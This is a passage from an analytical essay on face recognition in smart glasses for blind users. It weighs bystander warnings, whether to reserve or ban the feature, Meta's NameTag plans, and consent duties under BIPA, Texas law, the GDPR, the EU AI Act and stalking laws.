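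A maker can also prevent copied templates from working on other devices. Microsoft says that the templates in PeopleLens differ from those in any other system, so no other system can use them, but it doesn't explain how they differ. Each device could rearrange its templates by a secret rule. Suppose that a phone stores every template (x, y, z) as (z, −x, y). Anna's template from the earlier example, (2, 1, 2), becomes (2, −2, 1), and her new picture in daylight, (7, 4, 4), becomes (4, −7, 4). Their similarity is still 26 ÷ 27, or 0.963, because the phone rearranges both in the same way. If someone copies (2, −2, 1) to a phone that doesn't use this rule, the same picture scores only 10 ÷ 27, or 0.370, and the phone doesn't recognize her.

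Real templates are much longer, and so is the rule. It protects the templates but not the photos they were made from, so a former partner could still send a helper his holiday photos.

### A parent looking for a child in a crowd

A blind father whose six-year-old daughter has wandered off at a street festival would want nearly everything the last few paragraphs advise against. He would want his glasses to announce her name from as far away as possible without being asked, to report where they last recognized her, and to alert him if his sister's glasses detected her on the other side of the square. Honest users therefore sometimes need names from beyond speaking distance. The argument from equal access supports him, because a sighted father would also scan the whole crowd.

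Unlike a stalker, a father looking for his child needs to search for only an hour or so and has no reason to hide it. A maker could offer a search mode for one enrolled person that lifts the range limit for 30 minutes, shares the search with relatives nearby, and then deletes every record of it. The glasses would play a loud tone during the search, which wouldn't bother the father but would draw attention to a stalker. An abusive parent might still use the mode to find a child who is with the other parent, though the tone would give the child and the other parent some warning.

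Face recognition may not help the father much anyway. Adults in a crowd can easily hide a small child from the camera, and when TH wanted to try PeopleLens in a lunch hall with more than 100 people, the researchers found this technically infeasible. A location tracker in the girl's pocket works without a view of her face. The father's case is a good reason to allow longer range for a short time, but it gives little support to permanent histories or alerts that work every day.

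### Lights and sounds for bystanders

A maker can also tell bystanders what the device is doing, so that they can object or leave. TH's headset did this with a row of lights. A white light followed the nearest person and turned green when TH heard that person's name. In an earlier version the lights followed everyone in view, but people couldn't tell which light was theirs. With the final version, Morrison and colleagues saw children and adults use the light to get recognized and occasionally to hide. The boys in the later pilot had no light because the researchers couldn't certify a suitable battery for use without a researcher present.

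The recording light on camera glasses gives bystanders only limited warning. In an opinion piece, *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, Aboulafia (2026) describes the light on Meta's glasses as small, dim, and hard even for a sighted person to see from more than a couple of feet away, but gives no measurements. An owner can also tamper with the light, so an unlit one doesn't prove that the camera is off.

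Even a bright, tamper-proof recording light would not reveal face recognition, because a device can compute a template from a picture and discard the picture without recording anything. The maker could have the light turn on whenever recognition is running, but a blind user who runs recognition continuously would then have the light on all day, and the people around her would soon stop noticing it.

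Blind bystanders can't see any of these lights. In *If sighted people know, I should be able to know*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2022) surveyed 90 blind and low-vision people and 96 sighted people about 12 situations involving phones, smart glasses or security cameras. In each situation, 70% to 90% of the blind respondents said they could seldom or never tell whether a camera was capturing them. Most sighted respondents said they could tell at least sometimes, except with smart glasses, where more of them answered "seldom".

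The survey may slightly exaggerate the difficulty, because the researchers discarded responses they considered low-quality, including any from people with a visual impairment who said they always notice. It also asked about imagined situations, and about being filmed or photographed rather than face recognition.

The researchers then interviewed 16 of the blind and low-vision respondents. Six listened for the sound of a camera shutter, which the owner can mute. Eight relied on the camera's user or someone else to tell them. Some with low vision could see indicator lights, but five of the seven found smart glasses much harder to detect than phones. One blind woman said that even if someone promised to stop filming, she couldn't check.

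Twelve of the 16 people interviewed were more tolerant of a camera if the person using it had a disability. In the survey, blind and low-vision people felt more comfortable than sighted people in the situations with smart glasses. Six of the interviewees still objected to someone using a camera around the clock, which counts against continuous recognition. But one man would prefer a roommate who wore camera glasses all day, because he would at least know about the camera.

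Nine people wanted a sound or vibration to alert them to nearby cameras, as long as it didn't distract them or attract attention. A device could play a tone each time it recognizes someone. Blind bystanders would hear the tone, and it might warn a target that a man near her is using face recognition. Speaking her name aloud would warn her more clearly, but it would also tell everyone in earshot who she is.

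Sounds also reveal to others what the user is doing. TH felt awkward about other people hearing what his headset told him, so the researchers used lights instead. In Zhao and colleagues' 2022 interviews, four people complained that their screen readers already reveal when they are using a camera, while sighted people can film in silence. Many blind people avoid earphones because they need to hear what is around them. A compulsory tone would add to the inequality between blind and sighted users, so it makes more sense for rare functions such as the father's search than for every greeting.

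### Apps that detect nearby glasses

Bystanders can also scan for smart glasses. In February 2026, 404 Media's *This App Warns You if Someone Is Wearing Smart Glasses Nearby* described Nearby Glasses, an app that a hobbyist made after reading about people who secretly film others with Meta's glasses. The app scans for the distinctive Bluetooth signals that smart glasses send out and alerts the user when it finds what may be a pair.

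This is more useful than a light for a blind bystander, since a phone can read the alert aloud or vibrate. Several of the people interviewed in 2022 had asked for something similar. But the signal shows only that glasses are probably nearby, not who is wearing them or which way the camera points.

The app can't detect whether someone has enrolled a face either, because a stored gallery emits no signal. A woman in a train carriage would get the same alert whether a passenger's glasses stored her face template, stored only his family's faces, or had no face recognition at all. She would get no alert if a stalker used a phone app such as Seeing AI instead of glasses.

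## Reserving the feature for blind users, or banning it

Since bystanders can't tell whose faces a pair of glasses recognizes, some people want to restrict who gets familiar-face recognition. Makers could offer it to everyone, with safeguards, reserve it for assistive devices or verified blind users, or keep it out of consumer glasses.

### Who supports each option

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, argued in July for offering the feature to everyone. Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* quotes him as saying that blind people's top request is "who's in the room with me?" and that they mean people they know. He said that veterans with brain injuries wanted the feature too, and that he would use it himself at parties. He said the glasses would store encrypted data only about people the wearer had met in person while wearing them, after the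 person had introduced themselves or the wearer had said something like "this is David, remember this person."

A product for everyone needs no proof of disability, and mass production keeps it cheap. But Bosworth's safeguards only require that faces be enrolled through a live camera. They do not clearly require the other person's agreement, so a man who enrolled his partner before she left him would have followed the rules.

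Reserving the function for blind people is more common as a practice than as a campaign demand. OrCam and Envision build their devices for blind people, and the high prices discourage others from buying them. The equal-access argument fits this option best, because it justifies naming a friend for a blind woman but not for a sighted man who forgets names at parties. Reserving the function also keeps it away from most potential abusers.

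Civil liberties groups and organizations that help abuse survivors want face recognition kept out of Meta's glasses. When Meta removed its unfinished code for the feature in June, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) declared a victory on behalf of EFF in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*. Google's rules for apps on its own glasses prohibit face recognition and, Biometric Update reports, identifying people by voice. Applied strictly, these rules also block an app that tells a blind wearer her sister has come in.

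### The coalition letter, premise by premise

Seventy-five organizations wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on April 13, 2026. The ACLU of Massachusetts, the national ACLU and the New York Civil Liberties Union led the effort. Unions, privacy groups and the New York State Coalition Against Domestic Violence also signed. Two weeks earlier, EPIC (2026) and 63 other groups had signed a similar letter organized by the Consumer Federation of America.

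The April letter, published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), asks Meta not to release face recognition on any wearable device. Its argument has five premises:

1. Face recognition in inconspicuous glasses would let any wearer identify and profile everyone they meet, without those people knowing.
2. Stalkers, abusers, government agents and others would use it, and vulnerable groups would suffer most.
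3. Nobody could obtain meaningful consent from everyone affected.
4. The dangers "cannot be resolved through product design changes, opt-out mechanisms, or incremental safeguards".
5. The law doesn't yet protect people adequately, and Meta's record gives them no reason to trust it.

The first premise is about identifying strangers. It overstates even the reported plans for NameTag, which according to MacRumors would not have let wearers look up just anyone. It doesn't apply to a system with a gallery of 20 friends, which can name someone outside the gallery only through a false match.

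The second premise does apply to a small gallery, because a stalker needs to enroll only one person. The signers warn that abusers could track children, which a small gallery would also allow. Most of their other examples, such as abortion opponents waiting outside a clinic to identify everyone who enters, depend on naming strangers.

Even if friends consent to being in a gallery, the device can't ask every passerby for consent before checking their face against it. This is the letter's best argument against even a small gallery. The intrusion does little harm if the device deletes the passerby's face template within a second, but saving the template in a "pending" folder, as Meta's code would have done, lets the wearer or the company come back to it.

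The signers mostly assert the fourth premise without arguing for it. They are partly right, since even live-camera enrollment with a good liveness check stops only some abusers. If "resolved" means no abuse remains, hardly any product with a camera would pass. If it means the remaining risk is acceptable, the signers would have to weigh that risk against the benefits, but they never mention blind people.

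To explain their distrust of Meta, they cite more than $2 billion in settlements over biometric data, a $5 billion privacy penalty from the Federal Trade Commission, and a New York Times report that Meta dismantled its privacy review process in January 2025. Although none of this counts against OrCam, it does count against a small gallery run by Meta, because Meta could later widen the gallery with a software update. The camera and the recognition models would already be in place, so only the source of the templates would have to change.

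The letter therefore makes a strong case against identifying strangers. Its argument against a gallery of consenting friends relies mostly on the device having to check bystanders' faces too, and on distrust of one company.

The Washington Times (2026) quoted a broader principle from Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU: "Your glasses should not know my name." Taken literally, this would prohibit an OrCam from recognizing its owner's sister, even if she posed for the camera because she wanted to be recognized. If the principle means that each person may refuse to be recognized, it supports a consent requirement rather than a ban.

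Three Democratic senators, Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, left more room for safeguards. They asked Meta how it would obtain consent, test for bias and prevent misuse, according to Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout*.

### The plan to start at a conference for the blind

The internal document behind the New York Times report dates from May 2025. According to MacRumors's summary, Meta planned to release NameTag to attendees of a conference for the blind and then to the general public. The conference release never happened. The document also called for a launch during a "dynamic political environment", when groups likely to attack the company would be busy with other matters.

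Press accounts don't include Meta's reason for choosing the conference. Testing a feature first with the people who need it most would be sensible, and blind users would probably find faults that sighted engineers missed. Given the remark about distracted critics, though, the plan also looks like a way to get a sympathetic first audience.

Ariana Aboulafia, who leads a disability rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, takes the second view. She accuses Meta of trying to use accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for a tool that threatens everyone's privacy. She compares this with a Super Bowl advertisement that presented a Ring product as a way to find lost puppies. Aboulafia acknowledges that some blind people already use face recognition apps, but points out that NameTag could have identified anyone with a public account. She infers from that breadth and the wording of the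 document that helping disabled people wasn't Meta's main goal. She also expects the public to blame disabled people if the product does harm.

Her argument from breadth works well against the public-account version, which covers far more people than the family, friends and colleagues most respondents in Branham and colleagues' study wanted to identify. It works less well against the gallery Bosworth described in July. Meta's motives don't determine whether the function is worth having, since a blind woman can benefit from something a company built for profit. They matter more for predicting whether Meta would keep the gallery small.

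Meta told the Times in February that it often heard about interest in such a feature and that some products already offered it. In September, Meta spokesperson Dana Still told Mother Jones, for *Is Meta using disabled people to promote its glasses?* (2026), that the company had long worked with groups such as the Blinded Veterans Association and used their feedback to build better products. The statement didn't directly address privacy.

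### What blind people's organizations have said

The American Foundation for the Blind has been the most critical of the three large US organizations. According to Aboulafia, it called Meta's glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence." That remark describes how the glasses came about and doesn't oppose face recognition. Mother Jones reports that in a 2025 review for the Foundation, Steve Kelley, a vision rehabilitation therapist, found the glasses affordable but "not instantaneous or accurate enough for something like street crossings."

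The National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed 16 resolutions at its convention on July 7, a month after WIRED reported on the NameTag code. None of their titles mentions smart glasses or face recognition. One resolution criticizes Meta for defects that make Facebook hard to use with a screen reader, and urges it to set a target of July 1, 2027, for a substantial overhaul of the site. The Federation is evidently willing to criticize Meta, so its silence on NameTag probably reflects other priorities or disagreement among members rather than deference.

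The American Council of the Blind works with Meta. Its page *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* describes demonstrations and training paid for by a Meta grant, and events where the Council hands out glasses to eligible veterans. The page takes no position on face recognition.

No blind people's organization signed the April letter. One disability group, the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network, signed the letter from the Consumer Federation of America (2026) in March.

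Several organizations now have financial ties to Meta. In July, the company announced $2 million in grants to 30 groups, an average of about $67,000 each. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) announced funding for CNIB, a Canadian charity for blind people, which will pass users' experiences on to Meta's product teams. Mark Friedman, the founder of My Tech for All, told Mother Jones that many disability groups are short of money but that he doesn't think Meta has bought them. He expects groups that know the product well to be able to warn about privacy problems. Rebecca Monteleone, a disability studies professor, worries that the partnerships could make the glasses harder for regulators to challenge. Both could be right, and a clear statement on face recognition from any of these organizations would help show which effect is stronger.

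Bosworth's claim about the top request is hard to check. Blind people in earlier studies wanted to know who was around them, but participants in Gamage and colleagues' study mentioned reading text more often. The ten blind participants in Lee and colleagues' corridor test ranked distance, head direction and position as the most useful information, ahead of names. Meta's customers may well ask for names most often because their glasses already read text aloud.

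Not all blind people see Meta's glasses as made for them. Koever (2026) contrasts calls for a ban in Germany with the everyday help the glasses can give people with impaired sight. The article's headline is a quotation, *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* ("Meta has not developed an aid for the blind").

### Whether bystanders make allowances for a blind wearer

The case for reserving the function for blind users is stronger if bystanders object less to a camera on a blind person. For *The AT Effect* (2016), Profita and colleagues showed people videos of someone wearing a head-mounted device. Viewers were more positive when they knew that the technology was assistive, according to a summary by Lee and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues (2018) studied how willing bystanders are to share additional information with visually impaired users.

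Lee and colleagues measured the difference in 2020, using answers from 180 sighted people who had watched an online video of a blind person walking past with a camera, and from the 40 sighted people who had walked past a blind wearer in the corridor test. The scale runs from −3 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Online average | In-person average |
|---|---|---|
| It is okay for blind people to use this in public | 2.2 | 2.4 |
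| It is okay for anyone to use this in public | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| It is okay to use my picture once, for detection | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| I am uncomfortable with the camera recording me | −0.1 | 1.0 |

Both groups accepted blind wearers much more readily than wearers in general. They also objected more to recordings than to pictures used only once, which supports deleting bystanders' pictures and templates immediately.

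After the online participants watched a second video showing what the camera reported, their support for use by anyone fell. The number who felt uncomfortable about blind people using it rose from 38 to 50 of the 180, but that increase could be due to chance. The smaller in-person group became significantly more uncomfortable with blind wearers, so acceptance of blind wearers depends partly on not knowing what the device does.

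More than 85% of the online participants were willing to let a blind acquaintance's glasses recognize them. If they didn't know the wearer, more than half objected, although over 30% accepted it. This supports limiting recognition to a gallery of friends and counts against the public-account version of NameTag, even for blind users.

The participants liked technology more than most people probably do, and those in the corridor were 19 to 39 years old. By contrast, in a reader poll in Horne's article, 68% of 69 votes were against any face recognition in smart glasses, and another 14% were for allowing it only for people the wearer knows. The poll didn't mention blindness, and readers chose whether to vote, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the wearer's disability.

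The blind people in the videos also had a white cane or a guide dog. People may make no allowance for a blind woman who wears ordinary-looking glasses and has neither, because they don't know she is blind.

### Checking who is blind

A maker could put the function on ordinary glasses and unlock it only for people who prove they are blind. The American Council of the Blind already applies a similar rule by giving Meta's glasses only to veterans who are legally blind. In the United States, legal blindness usually means vision of 20/200 or worse in the better eye with correction, or a field of view no wider than 20 degrees.

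As an invented example, suppose that 10 million people own the glasses, that 1% of them are blind, and that 1 in 1,000 owners, blind or sighted, would abuse the function. Without a check, there would be 10,000 abusers. A perfect check for blindness would leave only the 100 who are blind. If 2% of the 9,900 sighted abusers got through with borrowed or forged proof, another 198 would remain. A stricter check might stop them, but if it wrongly refused 5% of the blind owners, 5,000 people would lose a function meant for them.

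In this example, even the leaky check cuts the number of abusers by 97%. The harm would fall by less, because the remaining blind abusers gain more from recognition than a sighted former partner does. A blind man who monitors his wife can prove that he is blind as easily as any other blind customer. A sighted man who lives with a blind woman could also use her glasses.

Proving eligibility can be a barrier. Oommen and Sharma found that blind people can struggle to photograph an ID well enough for a website to accept it. An optometrist or a charity could instead confirm a customer's eligibility in person and issue a code that unlocks one account. The maker would then never see a medical record, though someone would still have to stop people from selling their codes.

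Eyesight is also a poor measure of who needs help with faces. People with face blindness see normally but can't recognize others by their faces. An eye test would also miss some people with cerebral visual impairment, such as Nicola in the 2025 study by Gamage and colleagues, and the veterans with brain injuries whom Bosworth mentioned. A rule based on difficulty recognizing people would be fairer than one based on legal blindness. But eligibility would be harder to verify, and many of these people have no diagnosis to show.

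Reserving the feature for blind users could increase stigma. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026), a blog post, describes a letter to the Guardian from Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester. He wrote that most people who buy Meta's glasses from him have impaired sight or a learning difficulty. After a week of press coverage about "pervert glasses", his patients worried that strangers would assume the worst of them. T3's *Ray-Ban Meta glasses get a genuinely useful upgrade* reported the same fear in October.

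A special model for blind people might earn its wearers more goodwill, but it would also reveal their disability. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study didn't want that, and one said she wouldn't wear bulkier glasses because they would draw unwanted attention. Unlocking face recognition on a common model lets users keep their blindness private, though they would then have to explain themselves if someone objected to the camera.

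Restricting the function to dedicated devices would also make it expensive. Hindustan Times' *Meta Is Flooding the Market With Smartglasses* lists Meta's glasses at $299 to $499, while Envision's cost roughly four to twelve times as much. Blind users would depend on a shrinking group of makers. Seeing AI is free, but anyone can download it, so calling a product assistive doesn't reserve it for blind people.

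### Whether abusers would build their own tool

One objection to both reserving the feature for blind users and banning it is that a determined stalker will build his own tool, so restrictions mainly hurt blind people.

Building glasses that recognize faces is possible. For the corridor test, Lee and colleagues combined glasses that anyone could buy with an existing face recognition model. Their system usually answered in under a second and scored 0.77 for naming people, on a scale where 1 means no false or missed names. The two students behind I-XRAY built a more invasive system. A stalker needs to recognize only one person, which is easier than what either project did.

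But those builders were researchers and engineering-minded students, and a stalker can be determined without having their skills. The abusers whom Freed and colleagues describe mostly used the ordinary menus of phones and accounts. A restriction would stop many such abusers even if it never stopped a programmer.

An abuser without technical skill is more likely to switch to another finished product. Seeing AI would let him enroll a face today, but he would have to point a phone at people, which is more noticeable than wearing glasses. Keeping the function out of common glasses would still deny him the more discreet version.

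This protection would weaken if someone packaged the function as an app for camera glasses, and AI coding tools make such an app easier to build. Google bans these apps, but the ban may not stop them, since Google has not described any technical means of enforcing it. For a ban to work, a platform's owner would have to block such apps technically, or at least find and remove them quickly.

Most blind people, like most abusers, lack the skill to build a replacement. The blind people who did build one would have a tool with no liveness check, no enrollment cap and no way for a friend to withdraw. A ban on consumer glasses would push some blind users toward such tools. If the feature were reserved for blind users instead, those who could pass the eligibility check would not need them.

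## Legal duties of the user and the maker

Even where anyone may buy a device with familiar-face recognition, the law may require the user or the maker to get the enrolled person's consent. Which of them has this duty, if either, depends on where the user lives and where the device stores its templates.

The blind man in the earlier example wants his glasses to recognize his colleague Anna. If the glasses keep every template on the device, the maker never receives hers. Whether anyone has to ask her first in that case depends on whether she and the man work in Chicago, Houston or Berlin.

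### Illinois

In Chicago, the blind man probably needs Anna's signature. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA, covers any "scan of hand or face geometry". Before a private entity captures one, it must do three things:

1. Tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the scan.
2. Tell the person in writing what the scan is for and how long it will keep it.
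3. Receive a written release, which can be an electronic signature.

The act defines a private entity as "any individual, partnership, corporation" or other group, and it has no exception for household use. If the man asks Anna aloud and she agrees, he still hasn't met the requirements. He would also have to publish a policy on how long he keeps templates, and delete hers once it has served its purpose or within three years of their last interaction, whichever comes first.

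The legislature evidently had companies in mind when it passed BIPA. Its findings mention grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, and nearly all suits under the act have been against businesses. A judge might hesitate to apply the act to a blind man who wants to greet a colleague, but would have to explain why he is exempt when the act's wording covers "any individual".

Anna could sue for $1,000 if he was negligent and $5,000 if he acted intentionally or recklessly, or for her actual losses if those were higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation. A 2024 amendment limits her to one recovery for repeated scans made by the same method. Before the amendment, every scan counted as a separate violation under the court's 2023 decision in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle.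 If the glasses had recognized Anna ten times a day for 230 working days, that would have been 2,300 violations, or $2.3 million at the lower rate.

The amendment helps less with bystanders, because each is a different person. If the glasses computed templates of 100 strangers on the man's way to work, damages at the lower rate would total $100,000. A court might decide that a template deleted within a second doesn't count, but BIPA requires a release before anyone captures a scan, not only before they store it.

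The maker is in a better position. In *Barnett v. Apple Inc* (2022), three people sued Apple over the face and fingerprint recognition that unlocks its devices. The Appellate Court of Illinois upheld the dismissal of their case because they hadn't shown that Apple collected or possessed the data. Users chose to turn the features on, the data stayed on their own devices, and they could delete it.

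Those users had stored their own faces, whereas Anna's face is stored on someone else's glasses. A closer comparison is *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a federal case about the faceprints that Apple's Photos app makes of people in a user's pictures. According to UB Greensfelder's *Illinois federal court rules Apple may be in possession of biometric data* (2021), the judge refused to dismiss the claim, holding that BIPA can apply to a company that doesn't have exclusive control of the data. The ruling came early in the case and didn't decide whether Apple had broken the law.

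The plaintiffs in *Hazlitt* said the Photos app made faceprints automatically, whether or not users wanted them. Glasses that filled a "pending" folder with every face in view, as Meta's unfinished code would have done, look more like that app, while a user who deliberately enrolls a colleague is closer to the users in *Barnett*.

If courts follow *Barnett*, a maker can avoid BIPA's consent requirement by keeping templates on the user's device. Local storage protects Anna from a leak at the company, but it leaves a blind man with a legal duty that the company's lawyers would handle far better. A maker that stores faces on its own servers has a much weaker defense. That may be why Blink, which keeps its library in the cloud, doesn't offer Known Faces in Illinois.

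### Texas

In Houston, the blind man probably doesn't need Anna's consent. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires notice and consent only when someone captures a face "for a commercial purpose", a phrase the section doesn't define. Greeting a colleague is hard to describe as commercial, even during working hours. But a blind shopkeeper who enrolled regular customers so he could greet them by name would have to tell them and get their consent first, though not in writing.

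The maker sells glasses for profit, so its own purpose is commercial. But it would have a duty only if it is the one that "captures" Anna's face, which raises the same question as *Barnett*. If neither the maker nor the user has a duty, nobody was legally required to ask Anna's permission.

Even if someone did break the law, Anna couldn't sue under this section, because only the attorney general can seek its penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general may well pursue a large company but is unlikely to bring a case over a single enrollment.

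Amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026 exempt much AI development, but not systems used to identify a specific person, so the law still covers familiar-face recognition. Under another amendment, a company can't treat a person's picture being online as consent unless that person made it public. A woman who posts her own portrait may therefore have less protection than one whose friend posted it. This exception would matter most for systems that match faces against public accounts, such as the version of NameTag that Meta considered.

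### The GDPR

In Berlin, the answer depends mainly on whether the man's use is private. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a face template as biometric data, which Article 9 forbids anyone to process to identify a person unless an exception applies. The exception that best fits Anna is explicit consent. But Article 2(2)(c) exempts individuals engaged in purely personal or household activity from the whole regulation. The law firm Noerr's analysis, *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, treats this exemption as central to the law on private smart glasses.

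The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted an earlier version of the household exemption narrowly in *Ryneš* (2014). František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera at his home after unknown people had repeatedly attacked his family and broken their windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. His footage helped police identify two suspects, one of whom questioned whether the recording was legal. The court held that a camera system covering even part of a public space isn't a purely household activity. It added that authorities could consider his interest in protecting his family and property.

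A strict application of *Ryneš* to glasses would remove the household exemption whenever the wearer went outdoors. However, Ryneš's camera recorded the same neighbors day and night and stored the footage, while glasses can delete a stranger's face template immediately.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a less strict view on October 13. According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), the board accepts that wearers can qualify for the exemption, for instance when they share a photo with a friend or use translation in a private setting. Professional use doesn't qualify. A blind man is therefore probably exempt if he enrolls his sister to recognize her during visits at home, but probably not if he enrolls Anna to work with her. If he mainly wants to find Anna at lunch, lawyers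 could argue either way.

Without the exemption, he needs Anna's explicit consent and must be able to prove she gave it. If she withdraws it, he must delete her template. Spoken consent can be enough, but consent by email is easier to prove.

The other people in the office are a harder problem because the board considers valid consent from bystanders difficult to obtain and rejects consent given after a recording. On a strict reading, a blind employee might be unable to use face recognition at work, even if his friends there agree. Article 9 also allows national laws to permit biometric processing for reasons of substantial public interest, so a government could write an exception for assistive devices, with conditions such as immediate deletion of bystanders' templates.

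The user's exemption doesn't extend to the maker. A company that uses its servers to analyze pictures from the glasses has its own duties under the GDPR. If all the data stays on the device, the company's duties are less clear, but the Court of Justice held in 2018, in a case about Jehovah's Witnesses, that an organization can share responsibility for data it never sees. A European court could therefore hold a maker responsible in a case like *Barnett*.

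### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act barely affects a private person's gallery. Its obligations for people who use AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional use. Its ban on real-time face recognition in public places, which has narrow exceptions, covers only law enforcement.

But the maker may have duties. The act classes many systems for "remote biometric identification" as high-risk. The term covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. A gallery of 40 friends could count as such a database. The maker would then have to manage risks and test accuracy once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, but the act wouldn't require it to get Anna's consent.

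On December 1, European Commission vice president Henna Virkkunen warned that glasses could also fall under the act's rules on emotion recognition and on sorting people into categories by their biometric data, Biometric Update reported. OrCam's fully automatic mode, which announces a stranger as a child or a young woman, might count as sorting. The act also bans most emotion recognition at work, so the blind man's glasses could cause a legal problem if they inferred Anna's mood as well as named her.

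The table shows who needs Anna's consent under each law.

| Law | The blind man | The maker, if templates stay on the glasses | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's BIPA | Yes, in writing | Probably not, if courts follow *Barnett* | Anna |
| Texas's biometric law | No, unless his purpose is commercial | Unclear | The attorney general |
| GDPR | Probably for work, probably not for private use | Possibly | Anna and data protection authorities |
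| EU AI Act | No | No, though it may have other duties | Regulators |

### The same enrollment by a stalker

Now suppose that the user is sighted, that Anna is his former partner, and that he secretly enrolled her from a holiday photo.

In Illinois, the user probably violated the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) as soon as the device computed Anna's face template. BIPA excludes photographs, but in *Rivera v. Google* (2017) a federal judge refused to extend this exclusion to templates computed from them. Anna could claim $5,000 and ask the court to order the user to delete her template.

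BIPA requires a specific purpose and period, so if Anna had signed a release for "greeting you at home" while they were together, it wouldn't cover looking for her on the street after she left. He would also have to delete the template once the original purpose had ended.

Texas's biometric law doesn't help the victim, because the stalker's purpose isn't commercial. It might apply to a private investigator he hired, because the investigator works for money, like the one who searched for Mina, the survivor in Refuge's account.

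In the EU, he would struggle to claim the household exemption after *Ryneš* if he used the glasses to look for Anna in public. She could demand deletion, complain to the data protection authority, and seek compensation.

All of these remedies depend on Anna finding out about the enrollment.

A blind survivor who enrolls her abusive former partner's face is subject to the same rules as a stalker. Under BIPA, her abuser could sue her for $5,000, since the act has no exception for self-protection. Her safety might count as a legitimate interest under the GDPR, but she would also need an exception under Article 9, and none clearly fits. Texas law is more favorable to her because her use isn't commercial and the law exempts AI systems deployed to prevent or detect harassment. A company could perhaps offer her a warning service under that exemption, though it would still have to distinguish her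 from a stalker.

### Stalking and harassment laws

Stalking laws consider intent, so they can treat the survivor and the stalker differently, but they usually require more than one act.

Under the main US federal stalking law, prosecutors who rely on someone's use of the internet or another channel of interstate commerce must prove three further things:

- He intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate the victim, or to watch her for one of those purposes.
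- He engaged in a course of conduct, meaning two or more acts with a continuing purpose.
- His conduct made her reasonably fear death or serious injury, or caused substantial emotional distress, or was meant or likely to cause it.

State stalking laws vary. Illinois requires at least two acts directed at a specific person, which can include monitoring or observing someone with a device. The law applies only if the stalker knows or should know that his conduct would make a reasonable person afraid or distressed.

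In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions if there is one victim. The conduct must also amount to harassment, and the person must be someone who knows or ought to know that it does. The act's examples of stalking include following someone, loitering, and watching or spying on them. The stalking laws of Scotland and Northern Ireland also require at least two occasions.

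Suppose the former partner enrolls Anna's face on Monday, waits outside her gym on Wednesday, and follows her to the station on Friday. Waiting for her and following her already count as two occasions, so a prosecutor doesn't need the enrollment to establish a course of conduct. The prosecutor could still use it to show that he had planned to find her.

If police stopped him on Wednesday, the enrollment would matter much more, because they would need it as the first of two acts. His lawyer could argue that he had only saved an old picture on his own device, and that Anna couldn't have been alarmed by something she didn't know about. A prosecutor could answer that Anna would be alarmed once she learned of it, and that he enrolled her to watch her. On Monday evening, with only the enrollment, he probably hasn't committed stalking in either country.

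It is also unclear how courts would count continuous recognition. If he wears the glasses for a week and hears nothing, he has tried to find Anna thousands of times without coming near her. A court might treat each day's search as an act of monitoring, or it might require him to have observed her.

Victims can sometimes seek legal protection before a second incident. In England and Wales, a person can bring a civil claim over harassment they expect, and police can apply for a stalking protection order before any conviction. The order could forbid a man from using face recognition to look for his former partner. In both countries, if a court has already ordered him to stay away from her, a single approach may break that order.

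Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* for addressing misuse with existing laws and a general federal privacy law instead of special rules for glasses. This approach would suit the blind man, because punishing stalkers doesn't stop him from enrolling Anna. It would protect a target less, since stalking law mostly applies after someone has started to follow her. A general privacy law would help her more if it required makers to prevent foreseeable misuse. But if it exempted private individuals and local storage, it wouldn't cover the stalker's gallery.

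### Pressure for change in 2026

Senators Markey, Merkley and Wyden raised the question of private galleries in a letter to Meta on March 17 (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked whether users would be able to upload pictures of friends, relatives and coworkers and, if so, how Meta would verify that each person had given informed consent. They also acknowledged that face recognition "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users".

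Their question assumes that the company should check consent, but under *Barnett* that duty would probably fall on the user. Meta is better equipped to check consent than a blind user with a form, but it would need a reliable way to contact the person in the picture. Fox Rothschild's *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?* (2026) describes a later letter from Wyden and Markey that focused on recording and on the use of images to train AI.

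EPIC (2026) had already asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and regulators in nine states on February 13 to stop Meta's plan before launch. The nine included California, Colorado and New Jersey, but not Illinois or Texas. EPIC's examples involved identifying people at protests, clinics and places of worship, so a regulator could grant most of its request and still allow a gallery of consenting friends. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act against a maker but not against a user who stalks someone with their own glasses.

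The coalition letter in April added to the pressure on Meta. In early June, the Massachusetts House unanimously passed a consumer privacy bill that would let people sue over violations, The Next Web reported. The House vote alone didn't make it law. Texans lack such a right to sue, but consumer privacy laws normally bind businesses, so the right would be more useful against a maker than against a stalker.

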